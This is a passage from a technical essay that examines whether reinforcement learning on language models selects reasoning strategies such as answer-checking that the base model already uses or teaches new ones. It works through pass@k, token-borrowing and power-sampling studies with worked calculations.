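Their fine-tuning experiment is a cleaner test because it uses only one model. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B for 100 or 500 steps on about 15,000 short worked solutions. When reinforcement learning started from the 100-step model, enumeration, verification and backtracking did not rise as high as when it started from the base model. When it started from the 500-step model, enumeration and verification declined markedly later in the run. Fine-tuning on short solutions thus held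 back strategies that the same reinforcement learning would otherwise have made more common.

### Keywords against judged behaviours

The rises in that table depend on GPT-4o's judgements. For DeepSeek-Math-7B, Zeng and colleagues also counted responses with words such as "recheck", "wait" and "try again". The keyword count stayed low and almost flat through training, while the behaviours GPT-4o identified rose strongly. After reading the responses, the team concluded that keywords miss many real behaviours.

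That is probably true, but the paper's examples also raise doubts about the judge. In one, the model finds the angle between two lines by calculating a dot product and the lengths of two vectors. The paper presents this as implicit verification, although these are ordinary steps in solving the problem. Another example is meant to show a case that the keywords miss, but it contains "Let's try again", and "try again" was on the list. The judge's prompt may also have encouraged generous labels, because it instructed GPT-4o to "actively identify and emphasize beneficial behaviors".

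Changes in response length and format also make the count harder to interpret. DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses grew from about 300 to more than 1,200 tokens, and judged verification and enumeration rose by roughly the same factor. In the angle example, the untrained model didn't attempt the problem but asked what the question was for. Part of the rise may therefore reflect a model learning to answer. The jump in Mistral-Small-24B, from nearly 0% to about 50%, is harder to explain this way.

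### The same rollouts for two checkpoints

In an ordinary run, the starting model affects the outcome both by writing the rollouts that training selects from and through its weights, which determine how each update changes it. The twin with traces might learn checking faster simply because its rollouts contain more checks to reward.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the two roles. They took two checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Each checkpoint wrote a set of responses to arithmetic word problems, which the team saved and scored by coin flip. Both checkpoints then trained on both sets. Within each pair of runs, the two learners received identical responses with identical rewards for 500 updates, so any systematic difference in outcome had to come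 from the learner. The team repeated every combination 16 times and tested the models on 200 new problems:

| Responses written by | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Mean after | Best run after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | 3.1% | 9.5% |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 18.0% | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5% | 5.4% | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 27.2% | 57.0% |

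The 80.0% result is the most striking but the least typical. Without that run, the mean gain in its row falls from 4.5 points to 0.4, and the median run ended below its starting accuracy. Only one of the six statistical tests that Mao and colleagues planned remained significant after correction for multiple testing. It showed that the mid-training checkpoint changed more when trained on the pretraining checkpoint's responses (13.6 points on average against 1.8, counting gains and losses alike), but the planned tests did not establish that it improved more.

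The results also depend on the scoring rule. These models often answer a question and then invent another, and the main scorer could pick up a number from the invented one. Under a second rule, which ignored everything after the next "Question:", the pretraining checkpoint started at 41.5% and declined with training, while the mid-training checkpoint started at 14.5% and improved. The experiment supports the claim that the two checkpoints responded differently to training, but the difference may lie partly in how they present and end their answers.

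Mao and colleagues measured accuracy and did not count any reasoning strategy, but the algebra team could borrow their design. The team would save one set of algebra rollouts with their real rewards, train both twins on it, and measure checking in each. If the log-odds of checking rose about equally in both, the advantage that the twin with traces has in an ordinary run would come mainly from the checks it writes. If they rose much more in the twin with traces, its weights would also make checking easier to learn.

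Two models with the same baseline can respond very differently to training. Two other OLMo-2 checkpoints both solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems before training, but their best runs with rewards for correct answers reached 8.5% and 55%. Two models that both start out checking 4% of their answers could respond just as differently.

### Whether prior exposure is necessary

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the starting model must already show certain behaviours for this kind of improvement to occur, since reinforcement learning can amplify only what appears in successful attempts. Their experiments show that adding the behaviours helped Llama. They are weaker evidence that the behaviours are necessary, because training ran for only 250 steps. A behaviour too rare to spread within Llama's roughly 256,000 responses might still spread in a longer run.

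Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, offer an apparent counterexample. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with PPO on the MATH dataset, without first fine-tuning it on reasoning traces. When they rewarded only correct answers, they saw no search behaviour, such as backtracking or trying alternatives. They then added a small reward for longer responses. On one geometry problem, the model reached the impossible conclusion that a side had zero length, wrote that "we must re-examine the steps to see where we went wrong", and eventually found the correct answer, 141.

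The two Llama runs differed only in the length reward, so the environment clearly contributed. But the evidence for the behaviours is response lengths and example traces, with no counts of the behaviours before and after training. A length reward can also lead a model to keep writing after it has an answer, and restating the argument is an easy way to do that. In one probability problem, the model had its answer by step 7 and went on confirming it until step 23.

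Starting from an instruction-tuned model weakens the counterexample further. Ye and colleagues did no fine-tuning on traces, but Meta had already trained the model on example responses, some of which may have contained checks or corrections. The run therefore belongs either in the prior-exposure row of the two-by-two table or in neither row, because nobody outside Meta can say how much exposure there was. Ye and colleagues accept that backtracking and self-correction are already implicit in pretraining data.

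They also found that, with a different starting model, responses could get longer without the length reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote longer responses in mathematics when rewarded only for correct answers, but not on coding problems. Even for one model, then, whether responses got longer depended on the environment.

The base models in *SimpleRL-Zoo* are better evidence against a strict requirement. Judged verification rose in both Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B, which came out before OpenAI's o1, suggesting that an increase doesn't require traces from public reasoning models. Some earlier exposure may still be necessary, since verification started low rather than at zero. To fully control that exposure, researchers would have to pretrain a model from scratch on a known data mixture. Short of that, training the Llama-3.1-8B base model with Ye and colleagues' two rewards, with judged counts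 at every checkpoint, would remove the uncertainty about Meta's instruction tuning.

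## The difference between selecting a strategy and teaching it

The algebra team's fifth premise is that its environment taught checking rather than only selecting it. Training selects a strategy when the base model already produced it often enough for training to find and reinforce, and teaches a strategy when the base model would practically never have produced it whole. To apply this distinction, the team needs numbers for "often enough" and "practically never".

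The probability cut-off for saying that a model already had a strategy before training must be above zero. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model gives every token some probability at every step, and so gives every possible text some probability. Even a model that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write a given 20-token check once in $10^{100}$ attempts. If any probability above zero meant that the model already had the strategy, training could never teach anything.

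### A threshold tied to the run

GRPO can reinforce a complete strategy only if a rollout contains it. The team should therefore ask whether the base model would have been expected to produce the strategy among the rollouts drawn before its use rose. If $p_0$ is the base model's rate under the run's own settings and $N$ is the number of those rollouts, the expected number of uses is

$$E = N\,p_0$$

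If $E$ is at least 1, the strategy counts as selected. If $E$ is below 1, it may have been taught, subject to a condition about prompts explained below.

Suppose that checking starts to rise at step 100. With 128 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt, the run has drawn 102,400 rollouts by then, so the threshold is about one use in 100,000 responses. At a base rate of 4%, about 4,100 of those rollouts would have contained a check, so checking was selected by a wide margin.

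The rate has to come from the untouched base model. Suppose a strategy has a base rate of one in a billion, and 80 steps of training on other habits raise it to one in a thousand. The strategy will then appear in the rollouts and training will reinforce it, but only because the earlier training made it common enough to appear.

An expected count near 1 is weak evidence either way. The chance that at least one rollout contained the strategy is 5% when $E$ is 0.05, 63% when it is 1 and 95% when it is 3, so the team should report the count along with the label. The team may also want to count only uses in correct answers, because a use in a wrong answer earns no reward. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calculates that a correct solution with a probability of 1% is missing from 92.3% of groups of eight, which then produce no learning signal. If only one use in five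 falls in a correct answer that training can reinforce, the threshold rises from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 20,000.

It is hard to tell when a strategy starts to become more common. With 500 probe responses per checkpoint, the team would probably miss an increase from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. If it counts rollouts up to the first visible increase, $N$ will be too large, and the team will be more likely to label the strategy "selected". A strategy that falls below the threshold despite this bias is a better candidate for teaching.

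### The line moves with compute

A strategy with a base rate of one in a million would appear about 0.1 times on average in 102,400 rollouts. If the team draws 100 times as many rollouts at each step and the strategy's frequency still starts rising at step 100, the expected count is about 10. The same strategy, with the same environment and base model, could then count as taught in the small run and selected in the large one.

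This is acceptable if the label describes a run. In the large run, training could find and reinforce complete examples of the strategy. In the small run, it probably had to reinforce something else first, such as part of the strategy. But the label would mislead anyone who took it as a fact about the base model, so the team should also publish $p_0$ and $N$. Oddly, a strategy that stays rare for longer is more likely to count as selected, because more rollouts are sampled before it spreads.

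Fixed thresholds also depend on a sampling budget, though less obviously. Zhou classes a problem as out of reach if the base model has at most a 40% chance of solving it in 256 attempts, a success rate of about 0.2% or less. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, put the limit of a model's capability at about 2.3%, based on 128 attempts without a success. A problem that the base model solves 1% of the time is therefore within reach by Zhou's standard but not by theirs. Zhou states that the cut-offs are not fundamental constants.

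### Hard cases

Suppose that in each of these cases, 102,400 rollouts came before the strategy's use rose. The one-in-a-million strategy counts as taught, although there is about a 10% chance that at least one of those rollouts contained it. If the team saved its rollouts, it can search them for the strategy. The base rate is harder to establish, since even ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 base-model responses in which the strategy never appears.

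Some strategies appear only under an unusual prompt. Suppose the base model checks 90% of its answers when the prompt looks like a page from a teacher's answer book, but only one in ten million under the run's template. The expected number of checked answers in the run's rollouts is 0.01, so training did not select the strategy from them. Training elicited the strategy rather than building it up, because the base model could already carry it out from start to finish. Before calling a strategy taught, the team should therefore show that its rate is below the threshold both under the run's template and under prompts chosen to elicit it, excluding prompts that describe the strategy.

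A new strategy can also consist of known steps in a new order. Every strategy is made of parts that the base model knows, down to single words, so the team has to count how often the whole sequence occurs. Wang and colleagues imagine a five-step problem where the model gets each step right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the whole chain succeeds $0.3^5$, or 0.24%, of the time. Raising each step to 70% raises the chain to 16.8%. They call this a new capability because, at the original rate, 128 attempts would usually all have failed. But if the training problems called for that chain, the model would have completed it correctly about 250 times in 102,400 rollouts at that rate, often enough for selection. A chain of ten such steps would have an expected count of 0.6.

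A model can also use a strategy without succeeding at it. If a model attempts all five steps every time but usually makes a mistake on one of them, it already has the strategy, and training improves its accuracy. A model that almost never puts the steps in that order has to learn the order. Experiments that train on single steps and test on chains of steps need to distinguish these cases.

When a model applies a known strategy to a new kind of problem, whether the strategy counts as selected or taught depends on how narrowly the team describes it. The base model may check 4% of its answers overall but only one in ten million of its answers to systems of three equations. "Checking by substitution" then counts as selected, while "checking systems of three equations" falls below the threshold and counts as taught. If the training set contained no such systems, no rollout could have shown the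 narrower strategy, so it must have spread from checks on other problems. The fairest description is that training selected checking and extended it to systems of three equations. The team should choose its wording before it sees the results. Otherwise it could keep adding conditions ("systems of three equations with a fractional solution") until the base rate was low enough to call the strategy taught.

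In the last case, the model uses a strategy no more often than before training but now uses it at the right moments. A single rollout can contain a well-timed check, but it takes many rollouts to show that the model checks when its first answer is wrong and carries on when it is right. Training can build this pattern by rewarding well-timed checks one at a time, which selects among checks the model already makes and teaches it when to make them.

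Zhang and colleagues measured how much such choices can matter. They had their base model write a response, but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the accuracy gain from training. Using the base model's top choice at those positions, after the same opening word, recovered only about half. The base model could write nearly all of a good response if the trained model chose the tokens at a few points. The algebra team can measure timing in checking by comparing how often the model checks after wrong first answers with how often it checks after right ones, before and after training.

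### What pass@k measures

Much of the published dispute over selection and teaching rests on pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in $k$ attempts. Drawing only $k$ answers gives a noisy figure, so researchers usually draw a larger number $n$, count the $c$ correct ones and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

for each problem, then average over problems. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ answers that contain no correct one. If two of eight answers are correct, for example, 15 of the 70 possible sets of four miss both, so pass@4 is 55/70, or 79%.

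The formula also works for a strategy if $c$ counts the responses that use it. If a model uses a strategy in 0.5% of its responses, 256 samples would miss it about 28% of the time, although it would appear about 500 times in 102,400 rollouts. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) uses pass@8 and treats repeated sampling as a direct test of whether a correct reasoning path exists anywhere in the model's output distribution, but eight samples would miss a path with a rate of 0.5% about 96% of the time.

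### The argument from crossing curves

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* to argue that current reinforcement learning teaches no new reasoning. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1-8B with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning, mostly the SimpleRL-Zoo models. They used six benchmarks, ranging from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to AIME 2024, and drew 128 to 1,024 answers per problem, depending on the benchmark. They also tested models on three coding benchmarks and two sets of visual mathematics problems.

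The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

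Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model", and that training only makes good answers easier to sample. By contrast, a Qwen model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces stayed well above its base model at every $k$. Their argument has four steps:

1. If the base model gives a correct answer within $k$ attempts, it can already reason its way to that answer.
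2. At large $k$, the trained model solves no problems that the base model cannot solve.
3. A model that solves no new problems has learned no new way of reasoning.
4. What holds for these runs holds for current RLVR in general.

The second step is less secure than the curves suggest. Among the coding problems that Yue and colleagues list individually, the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model missed. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms. All six versions had a slightly higher pass@256 on MATH-500 than the base model's 96.2%, and three were slightly ahead on held-out problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions. The base model was therefore not ahead everywhere, though the largest of these leads was 1.2 points, which is too small to show that anything new was learned.

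Training may also have taught the model something even if the curve is lower afterward, since a model can learn to solve ten problems and forget how to solve twenty. Zhou attributes the forgetting to sampling. When a correct solution is rare, most groups contain no example of it, while updates from easier problems keep changing the same weights. The solution can then become too rare to find before training has reinforced it.

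### Correct answers from bad reasoning

A correct answer may be a guess. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) found that a Qwen2.5-7B model solved every problem in a set of probability problems within 8,192 attempts, but the set had only 30 possible answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing at random 1,024 times per problem would give the right answer at least once on about 64% of problems.

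Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For GSM8K, they found at least one sound solution from the base model for 24 of 25 problems. For AIME 2024, they first removed questions that the model could sometimes answer without reasoning, then found a sound solution for five of six problems, excluding one unclear case. They also saw the same crossing in coding, where a lucky guess is very unlikely because a program has to pass a set of tests. The coding results are stronger evidence against the objection, because the hand-checked samples are small and readers can miss errors.

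One of the base-model solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct reaches the right answer, 73, through two errors that cancel. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924, which is 100 too low, then subtracts 805 where it should subtract 905. The response is still good evidence about strategies, because the model does backtrack. Earlier in the solution, it gets a negative number of residents, notes that this is impossible, and starts again.

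*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove lucky answers on a large scale with CoT-Pass@K, a measure that counts a response only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 judged each response three times. In one rejected response, Qwen2.5-32B wrongly assumed that a rhombus was a square but still got the correct answer, 480.

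By this measure, a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained with DAPO stayed ahead of the base model on AME 2024 and 2025 at up to 1,024 attempts. The advantage was less apparent on MATH-500 and the AMC 2023 competition, and absent on Minerva. The result depends on the judge. If it sometimes passes bad reasoning, that mostly helps the base model at large $K$, because a single mistaken pass in 1,024 attempts counts the problem as solved. Base models often skip steps, so a judge that rejects sound solutions for being too brief could exaggerate the trained model's lead. Wen and colleagues checked some of the judge's verdicts on difficult problems by hand.

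Wen and colleagues' theory describes selection. They prove that GRPO on average favours sound reasoning if it leads to correct answers more often than unsound reasoning does, just as it favours any strategy that comes with more correct answers. But if no sampled response contains sound reasoning, GRPO has none to reinforce. So they give good reason to think that training improves reasoning as well as answers, but not that the base model's rollouts lacked sound reasoning.

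Other researchers account for guessing by requiring models to solve problems more reliably. Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@$\tau$, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction $\tau$ of its attempts. On harder versions of five kinds of mathematics problem, the untrained model solved 14.9% of problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, and a version trained with GRPO solved 22.7%. When the threshold was four fifths, the figures were 1.1% and 12.0%. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32 attempts, on the grounds that larger values reward repeated guessing.

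Both choices make sense for judging how useful a model is, but they can miss the rare strategies that the fifth premise is about. Under a threshold of one fifth, the algebra team's 4% rate of checking would count as zero. With 32 attempts, a strategy used in 0.5% of responses would have only a 15% chance of appearing at least once, although training would have hundreds of examples of it to reinforce. To exclude guesses without excluding rare strategies, the team has to read the responses.

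### Answers and strategies

Pass@k counts correct answers, so it can miss a new strategy. If the base model solves a problem by trying every case and the trained model solves it by algebra, their pass@k curves don't show the difference. Pass@k can also rise when there is no new strategy, because a model that only becomes more accurate at each step of a familiar method can start to solve problems it never solved before.

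Yue and colleagues also tested whether the trained model's responses were unusual for the base model. They used *perplexity*, which is low when a model gives the tokens of a text high probability on average. On two AIME problems, the base model's perplexities for the trained model's responses were in the lower part of the range for its own responses. This supports the view that the trained model writes what the base model was already likely to write, but the test covered only two problems, and perplexity can be low even if a few decisive tokens are very unlikely. Suppose a 1,000-token response has a perplexity of 1.20. If a new strategy replaced five of its tokens with ones to which the base model gives a probability of 1% each, those five together would have a probability of one in ten billion, but the perplexity would rise only to about 1.23.

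A pass@256 test of the base model is also a better guide to which problems training could have solved than to which strategies it could have found. In their longest run, Yue and colleagues trained on 2,000 problems for 450 steps, with 128 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt. That is 460,800 rollouts, or about 230 per problem, so 256 samples per problem give a fair idea of which training problems the run could have found solutions to, apart from differences in temperature and length limit. But training can find a strategy on any of the 2,000 problems, so a strategy that never appears in 256 answers to one problem may have appeared many times elsewhere in the run.

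Pass@k is much better evidence for selection than for teaching. If the base model solves a problem within a few hundred attempts using the same strategy as the trained model, training did not need to teach that strategy. For example, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports on 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training, when it always chose the most likely token, but got right afterward. Sampling the base model 64 times solved all 29. If the base model fails every attempt, training may still have selected the strategy, because the model could have produced it somewhere in the run's hundreds of thousands of rollouts.

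### Longer training

Critics of the fourth step say that the runs were too short for exploration to find anything new. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, more training reduced coverage. Between steps 150 and 450, one-attempt accuracy on the held-out Omni-MATH problems rose from 25.1% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 68.3% to 63.9%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* describes a run that continued for 2,000 steps after an apparent plateau and raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. The paper calls this a modest reasoning gain, but we can't tell from one-attempt accuracy whether the model learned anything the base model never produced.

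NVIDIA's ProRL team claimed that prolonged training expands what a model can solve. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, compared the ProRL models with their starting model. Most tests allowed between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per problem. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 problems that the starting model had not, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. On one hard graph-colouring task, the first version was right 96% of the time with a single attempt, against 12% for the starting model, yet both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzle tasks, the first version still did better than the starting model at the largest number of attempts tested.

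Some of the 48 gains will be luck. If both models solve a problem once in 4,096 attempts on average, and each gets 4,096 attempts, there is a 23% chance that only the trained model will succeed. The lasting leads on three tasks are harder to attribute to luck. But the starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, so it probably had common strategies such as backtracking before ProRL began.

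*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard RLVR cannot effectively push a model beyond what its base model can solve, because the problems that most need a new approach provide no reward. The paper would count this limit as moved if the trained model could solve problems that the base model could not, given the same large number of attempts. That would be good evidence of a new ability. To show that the ability came from a new strategy, someone would still have to identify the strategy in the trained model's solutions and search for it in as many base-model responses as the training run had sampled before the strategy became more common.

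## Experiments that point to selection

If training only selected the algebra team's checking habit, researchers should be able to trace the habit to the pretraining data or bring it out of the base model without reinforcement learning. They have tried both with other strategies, and the results mostly support selection. But in several of the experiments, the base model received information from the trained model, so the results are weaker evidence of what the base model could have done alone.

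### Pretraining on known formats

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained their own small models, so they knew every solution format that the models had seen. The models had 150 million or 1 billion parameters. They trained on mathematical documents and on up to three sets of solved problems:

- TinyGSM has 12.3 million solutions, each written as a Python function with the same name.
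- OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million solutions, with Python code between special tags.
- OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million solutions in words.

The team then trained each model with PPO on school word problems from GSM8K, rewarding only correct answers. They identified code in either format by searching the text for the function name or the tags, so the counts did not depend on a judge.

With the usual settings, each model settled on one format and largely dropped the others. A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three sets switched to TinyGSM code within its first pass through the questions, and its accuracy rose most during the same period. The winner varied with the mixture and the size of the model:

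| Parameters | Solved problems in pretraining | Format after training | Most accurate format at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | All three sets | TinyGSM code | Yes |
| 150 million | TinyGSM, four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM code | Yes |
| 150 million | TinyGSM, eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 code | No |
| 1 billion | All three sets | Words | No |
| 1 billion | TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct2 | Words | No |

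The format that was most common at the start did not always become dominant either. With four copies of OpenMathInstruct1, the untrained model used that dataset's format in 62% of its responses and TinyGSM's in 28%, yet TinyGSM's became dominant. With eight copies, the starting shares were similar, but OpenMathInstruct1's format became dominant. That model ended up less accurate than the one with four copies, and its accuracy fell near the end of training. In the larger model pretrained on all three sets, answers in words became dominant despite being the rarest format at the start.

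The selection curve does not predict these upsets. If each format's accuracy stayed fixed, the more accurate format would always gain on the less accurate one, whatever their starting shares. Perhaps accuracy improved faster in some formats than in others, or the updates strengthened some formats more easily. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model favours words because it is better able to answer correctly in them. A strategy can take over without being the best one the model had, so the algebra team cannot infer from the spread of checking that checking was the most useful habit available.

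*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares solutions from several families of released models before and after reinforcement learning, and finds a similar shift in how often they use different strategies. But if only the developer knows what a base model trained on, a strategy that seems new might already have been in its data. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, knew that each winning format was in the training data and roughly how many examples of it there were.

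They also changed the base model's training data while keeping the reinforcement learning the same. Doubling the copies of OpenMathInstruct1 reversed which format dominated after reinforcement learning, even though the two base models had used the formats about equally often. Sampling the base models alone would have given little reason to expect this difference.

The experiment was not designed to detect a new strategy. Any response without recognised code counted as words, so a new way of reasoning in words would have been counted the same way as an imitation of OpenMathInstruct2. Choosing a format does not explain all of the improvement, because a model pretrained on TinyGSM alone still became more accurate. Its code became more uniform, for example in how it quoted the question, but that may not be the whole reason. Each format had millions of examples in pretraining, so we can't infer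 from the results what happens to a strategy that the base model uses once in a million responses.

### Borrowing one token in 25

Zhang and colleagues recovered 90.5% of the gain in AIME accuracy from training when they let Qwen3-4B-Base borrow about 4% of its tokens from the trained model. Their program wrote each response with both models at once:

1. Both models read the problem and the response so far, and each assigns a probability to every possible next token.
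2. The program compares the two models' most likely tokens.
3. If these differ, it writes the trained model's token.
4. If they are the same, it samples a token from the base model at a temperature of 0.6.
5. It adds the new token to the text that both models read, and repeats the process until the response ends or reaches 8,192 tokens.

Accuracy reached 18.44%, compared with 10.00% for the base model and 19.32% for the trained one. The borrowed tokens also changed what the base model wrote around them. Responses averaged 6,217 tokens, compared with 3,248 for the base model alone.

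One problem asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The base model can factor the equation into two families of solutions, but it failed to solve the problem in any of 16 attempts. One of the combined responses reaches a total of 118, with 51 pairs in one family and 67 in the other. At that point, the base model's most likely next token would start a new section, but the trained model's is "Wait". The response continues with "Wait" and checks whether the families overlap. Both contain $(0, 0)$, so it corrects the total to 117, the right answer. After the word "Wait", the base model wrote most of the check itself.

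This is good evidence that the base model could carry out the check, but much weaker evidence that it could have chosen to start one, because the trained model made that choice. A combined response contains about 250 borrowed tokens. Even if each token settled only a choice between two words, together they could carry 250 bits of information, while specifying an AIME answer takes only ten. The borrowed tokens could therefore guide the solution even if they don't pass on the answer directly.

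The high recovery rate is also partly a result of the method. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, made the same kind of replacement with four pairs of models, but always used the most likely token where the models agreed. The combined responses necessarily matched the trained models' accuracy exactly, because this procedure reproduces the trained model's own response token by token. Zhang and colleagues sampled where the models agreed, so a high recovery rate was likely but not guaranteed.

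Akgül and colleagues found that the trained model's preferred token differed from the base model's at only 1% to 4% of positions. At those positions, the base model usually ranked the trained model's choice about second. They write that this choice was always among the base model's top five, but their table shows exceptions at 0.01% to 0.12% of positions. At the highest of these rates, a 6,000-token response would contain about seven exceptions.

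A response can be unlikely even when each choice in it is fairly likely. If a solution depends on three borrowed tokens, and the base model would have chosen each of them 20% of the time, it would make all three choices once in 125 responses, or thousands of times in the 471,040 rollouts of Zhang and colleagues' 460-step training run. If the solution depends on ten such tokens, the base model would make all ten choices about once in 10 million responses, or an expected 0.05 times in the whole run. So the 4% figure is compatible with either selection or teaching. Which is more likely depends on how many of the borrowed tokens are decisive, and probably most of them aren't. In successful responses to problems that the base model had always failed, about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording.

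Akgül and colleagues have better evidence for selection from an experiment whose method uses no model trained with reinforcement learning. They collected a few hundred responses from a base model to problems it solved only sometimes. At points where the base model was uncertain, they trained it towards the tokens in correct responses and away from those in incorrect ones. They report that this matched or exceeded full reinforcement learning on six mathematics benchmarks, across three model families. All the training text came from the original base model, so the method could not have depended on a strategy that became common only partway through training. However, they compared accuracy, and the two methods could have reached similar scores with different strategies.

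### Opening words and fixed rules

The first borrowed token was "Alright" in all 1,920 combined responses on AIME. With only this word borrowed, the base model recovered 35% of the gain. This mostly avoids the issue of borrowed information, because the word is the same for every problem and can't contain a hint about the answer.

The 35% is a rough estimate. The base model's accuracy varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across repeated runs, and making it start with "Alright, I" recovered only 17%.

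Wang and colleagues found a larger effect on the easier problems of MATH-500. After 300 steps of GRPO, the probability that Olmo-3-7B would begin with a paragraph break and "Okay" rose from 14% to 65%. For Qwen3-14B, the probability of "Alright," rose from 4% to 58%. When the Olmo base model continued from an opening written by the trained model, it was about as accurate as the trained model. On these problems, training may have mostly added a preference for one way of starting.

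Wang and colleagues also showed that such a word can get its effect from training data. "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo's mid-training data. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of that data and repeated the mid-training. When responses started with "Chicken", the new model scored 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data. The word therefore seems to bring out a style of solution that the model already associates with it. "Okay" still worked after the edit, probably because the model had begun to associate it with reasoning before mid-training.

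An opening accounts for less of the gain on AIME. With the first word kept the same, the later borrowed tokens added another 5.2 percentage points, or 56% of the gain. Some of these tokens start checks, but inserting reflective words by fixed rules did not help. When one rule made the base model write "Wait" every time it started a new section right after a formula, accuracy fell from 10.00% to 4.48%.

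Another rule inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely next tokens. This reduced accuracy over all responses to 6.25%. All 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong, but the insertions may not have caused every failure, because the rule may apply most often when a solution is already going badly.

These failures mean that the algebra team can't assume a higher rate of checking explains a rise in accuracy. The base model may still be able to place checks well, because Zhang and colleagues tried only simple rules, and a rule that took account of the solution so far might do better.

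### Sharpening the base model's distribution

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to match reinforcement learning using only a base model's own probabilities. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the base model gives to a complete response $x$, their method, *power sampling*, aims to produce that response with a probability proportional to

$$p(x)^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha$ set to 4, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The method uses no reward, answer key or trained model.

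Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token's probabilities separately. Suppose a response can start with A or B. A has a probability of 40% and always leads to the same solution. B has a probability of 60%, split equally between three solutions. With $\alpha = 2$, power sampling weights A by $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and B by $3 \times 0.2^2 = 0.12$, so the response starts with A 57% of the time. Sampling at the corresponding temperature weights A by $0.4^2$ and B by $0.6^2$, so the response starts with A only 31% of the time. Power sampling therefore favours a first step that leads to one likely solution over one that leads to several less likely solutions.

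Karan and Du approximate these weights, because calculating them for every possible response would be impossible. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random point in the text so far, and rewrites everything after it. It keeps either the old version or the new one, using a rule that favours likely text. After ten attempts, it moves on to the next block. The process generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

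For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the results came close to those of GRPO training on the MATH dataset:

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval (coding) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

This is strong evidence that the base model could already solve many of the problems that training seemed to teach it to solve. Lowering the temperature accounts for 19 of the 25 points that power sampling gained on MATH-500, so the more elaborate method added only 6. Power sampling's largest win over GRPO, on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, is partly due to GRPO having lowered that model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports that a faster version of power sampling matched or exceeded the original on 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark,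 but none of the benchmarks was AIME.

Zhang and colleagues tested power sampling on AIME and found no consistent benefit. On the 2024 problems, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 10.0% with ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6, 9.6% with power sampling and 23.1% after reinforcement learning. On the 2025 problems, it scored 13.8% with power sampling, compared with 13.3% when always choosing the most likely token. On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from training for three base models. These results differ from the original ones partly because the baseline was sampled at 0.6, which already sharpens the distribution somewhat.

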